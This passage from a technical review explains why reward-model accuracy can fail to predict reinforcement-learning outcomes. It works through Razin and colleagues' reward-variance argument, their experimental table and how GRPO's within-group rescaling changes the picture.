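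The benchmark also resembled the final test unusually closely, because its labels, most of the training prompts and the final votes all came from Chatbot Arena. Ma and colleagues (2026) report a similar advantage from a close match. Accuracy on their personalized benchmark predicted personalized results better than accuracy on earlier benchmarks did, for both best-of-N and PPO.

The figure of 0.77 is also uncertain. With nine reward models, its 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, and the team found the best measures only after comparing many. The measures also had only small differences to predict, since users would prefer the best of the nine policies to the worst only about 56% of the time.

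### Why the size of score gaps matters

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason why accuracy can fail to predict the result of reinforcement learning. Accuracy depends only on the order of the reward model's scores, while the speed of learning also depends on how far apart the scores are.

Take a policy that can give only two responses, A and B, with rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$. It gives A with probability $p = \sigma(z)$, where $z$ is the number that training adjusts. The expected reward is $J = p\,r_A + (1-p)\,r_B$, and its gradient is

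$$\frac{dJ}{dz} = p(1-p)(r_A - r_B).$$

If both responses are equally likely, $p(1-p)$ is 0.25. A reward model that scores A 0.01 higher than B then gives a gradient of 0.0025, and one that scores A 1.0 higher gives a gradient of 0.25. Both models rank the responses correctly, so they have the same accuracy, but the second model's gradient toward A is 100 times as large.

For a real policy with many possible responses, Razin and colleagues measure the spread by the reward variance,

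$$V = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi}[r(x,y')]\big)^2\Big],$$

where $\pi$ is the policy and $x$ the prompt. In the example, $V$ is 0.000025 for the small gap and 0.25 for the large one. They prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to $V^{-1/3}$, with $V$ averaged over the training prompts. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long. For a simplified kind of policy, they also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow while a very inaccurate one is fast. In best-of-N sampling, by contrast, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

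Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. A reward model might give clearly different scores to one policy's responses but nearly equal scores to another's. This could be why the Llama-based reward models ranked Tulu's responses well but trained it poorly, although Malik and colleagues did not report the variance.

To test the theory, Razin's team trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy and used ArmoRM's scores as the true reward. Five reward models learned from different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from other models. A sixth had perfect accuracy by construction, because it kept ArmoRM's order but squeezed the scores together. The team put all the reward models on a common scale before measuring their variance:

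| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with the policy's own responses | 0.630 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6 | 73.2 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0 | 75.8 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6 | 75.4 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7 | 76.2 |
| Perfect order, squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100 | 100 |
| True reward (ArmoRM) | 0.256 | 100 | 100 |

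The perfectly accurate model with squeezed scores raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. For roughly the first two of six passes through the data, one of the imperfect models worked better than training directly on the true reward. After the first pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance, −0.40 with accuracy and 0.94 with an average of the two.

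The negative correlation for accuracy comes partly from including the squeezed model, as the team notes. Among the five ordinary reward models, variance and accuracy on the policy's own responses rise together, so their results can't separate the effects of the two. The table also shows that a benchmark can mislead. The reward model not trained on the policy's responses was the most accurate of the five on other models' responses but the least accurate on the policy's own, and reward models of this kind trained policies poorly.

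Variance mostly predicts how quickly a policy improves, and the correlations describe an early stage of training. With longer training, the true reward levels off sooner under an imperfect reward model and may fall. High variance also doesn't help if the scores are wrong. In a second experiment with four public reward models, training with the highest-variance model raised that model's scores the most, but its low accuracy kept the true reward from rising as much.

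GRPO changes part of this argument because it rescales the rewards within each group. If half the responses in a group are A and half are B, the advantages are 1 and −1 whether the reward gap is 0.01 or 1.0, so the gradients no longer differ as 0.0025 and 0.25 did.

The relative gaps between scores within a group still matter. If a reward model scores three responses 0, 0.01 and 1, their advantages are −0.72, −0.70 and 1.41, so the policy learns almost nothing about the difference between the first two. A reward model that ranks the responses identically but scores them 0, 0.5 and 1 gives advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Razin and colleagues report that the implications of their theory also hold in experiments with GRPO.

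Rescaling can also amplify noise. If all the responses to a prompt are equally good but their scores differ by 0.01 because of noise, GRPO gives that difference as much weight as a gap of 1.0 on another prompt.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* doubled a thinking judge's reward for correct verdicts on a pair if most of its verdicts were right in both orders. This bonus was meant to make the judge more consistent, but it had no effect under GRPO. Every correct verdict in a group received the same doubling, so the same arithmetic canceled it.

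Reward variance can't explain why the thinking judges trained worse policies in that study, because online DPO uses only the judge's choice of the better story, not the size of the score gap. The explanation more likely involves which pairs the judges got wrong, or the gold evaluator's own preferences.
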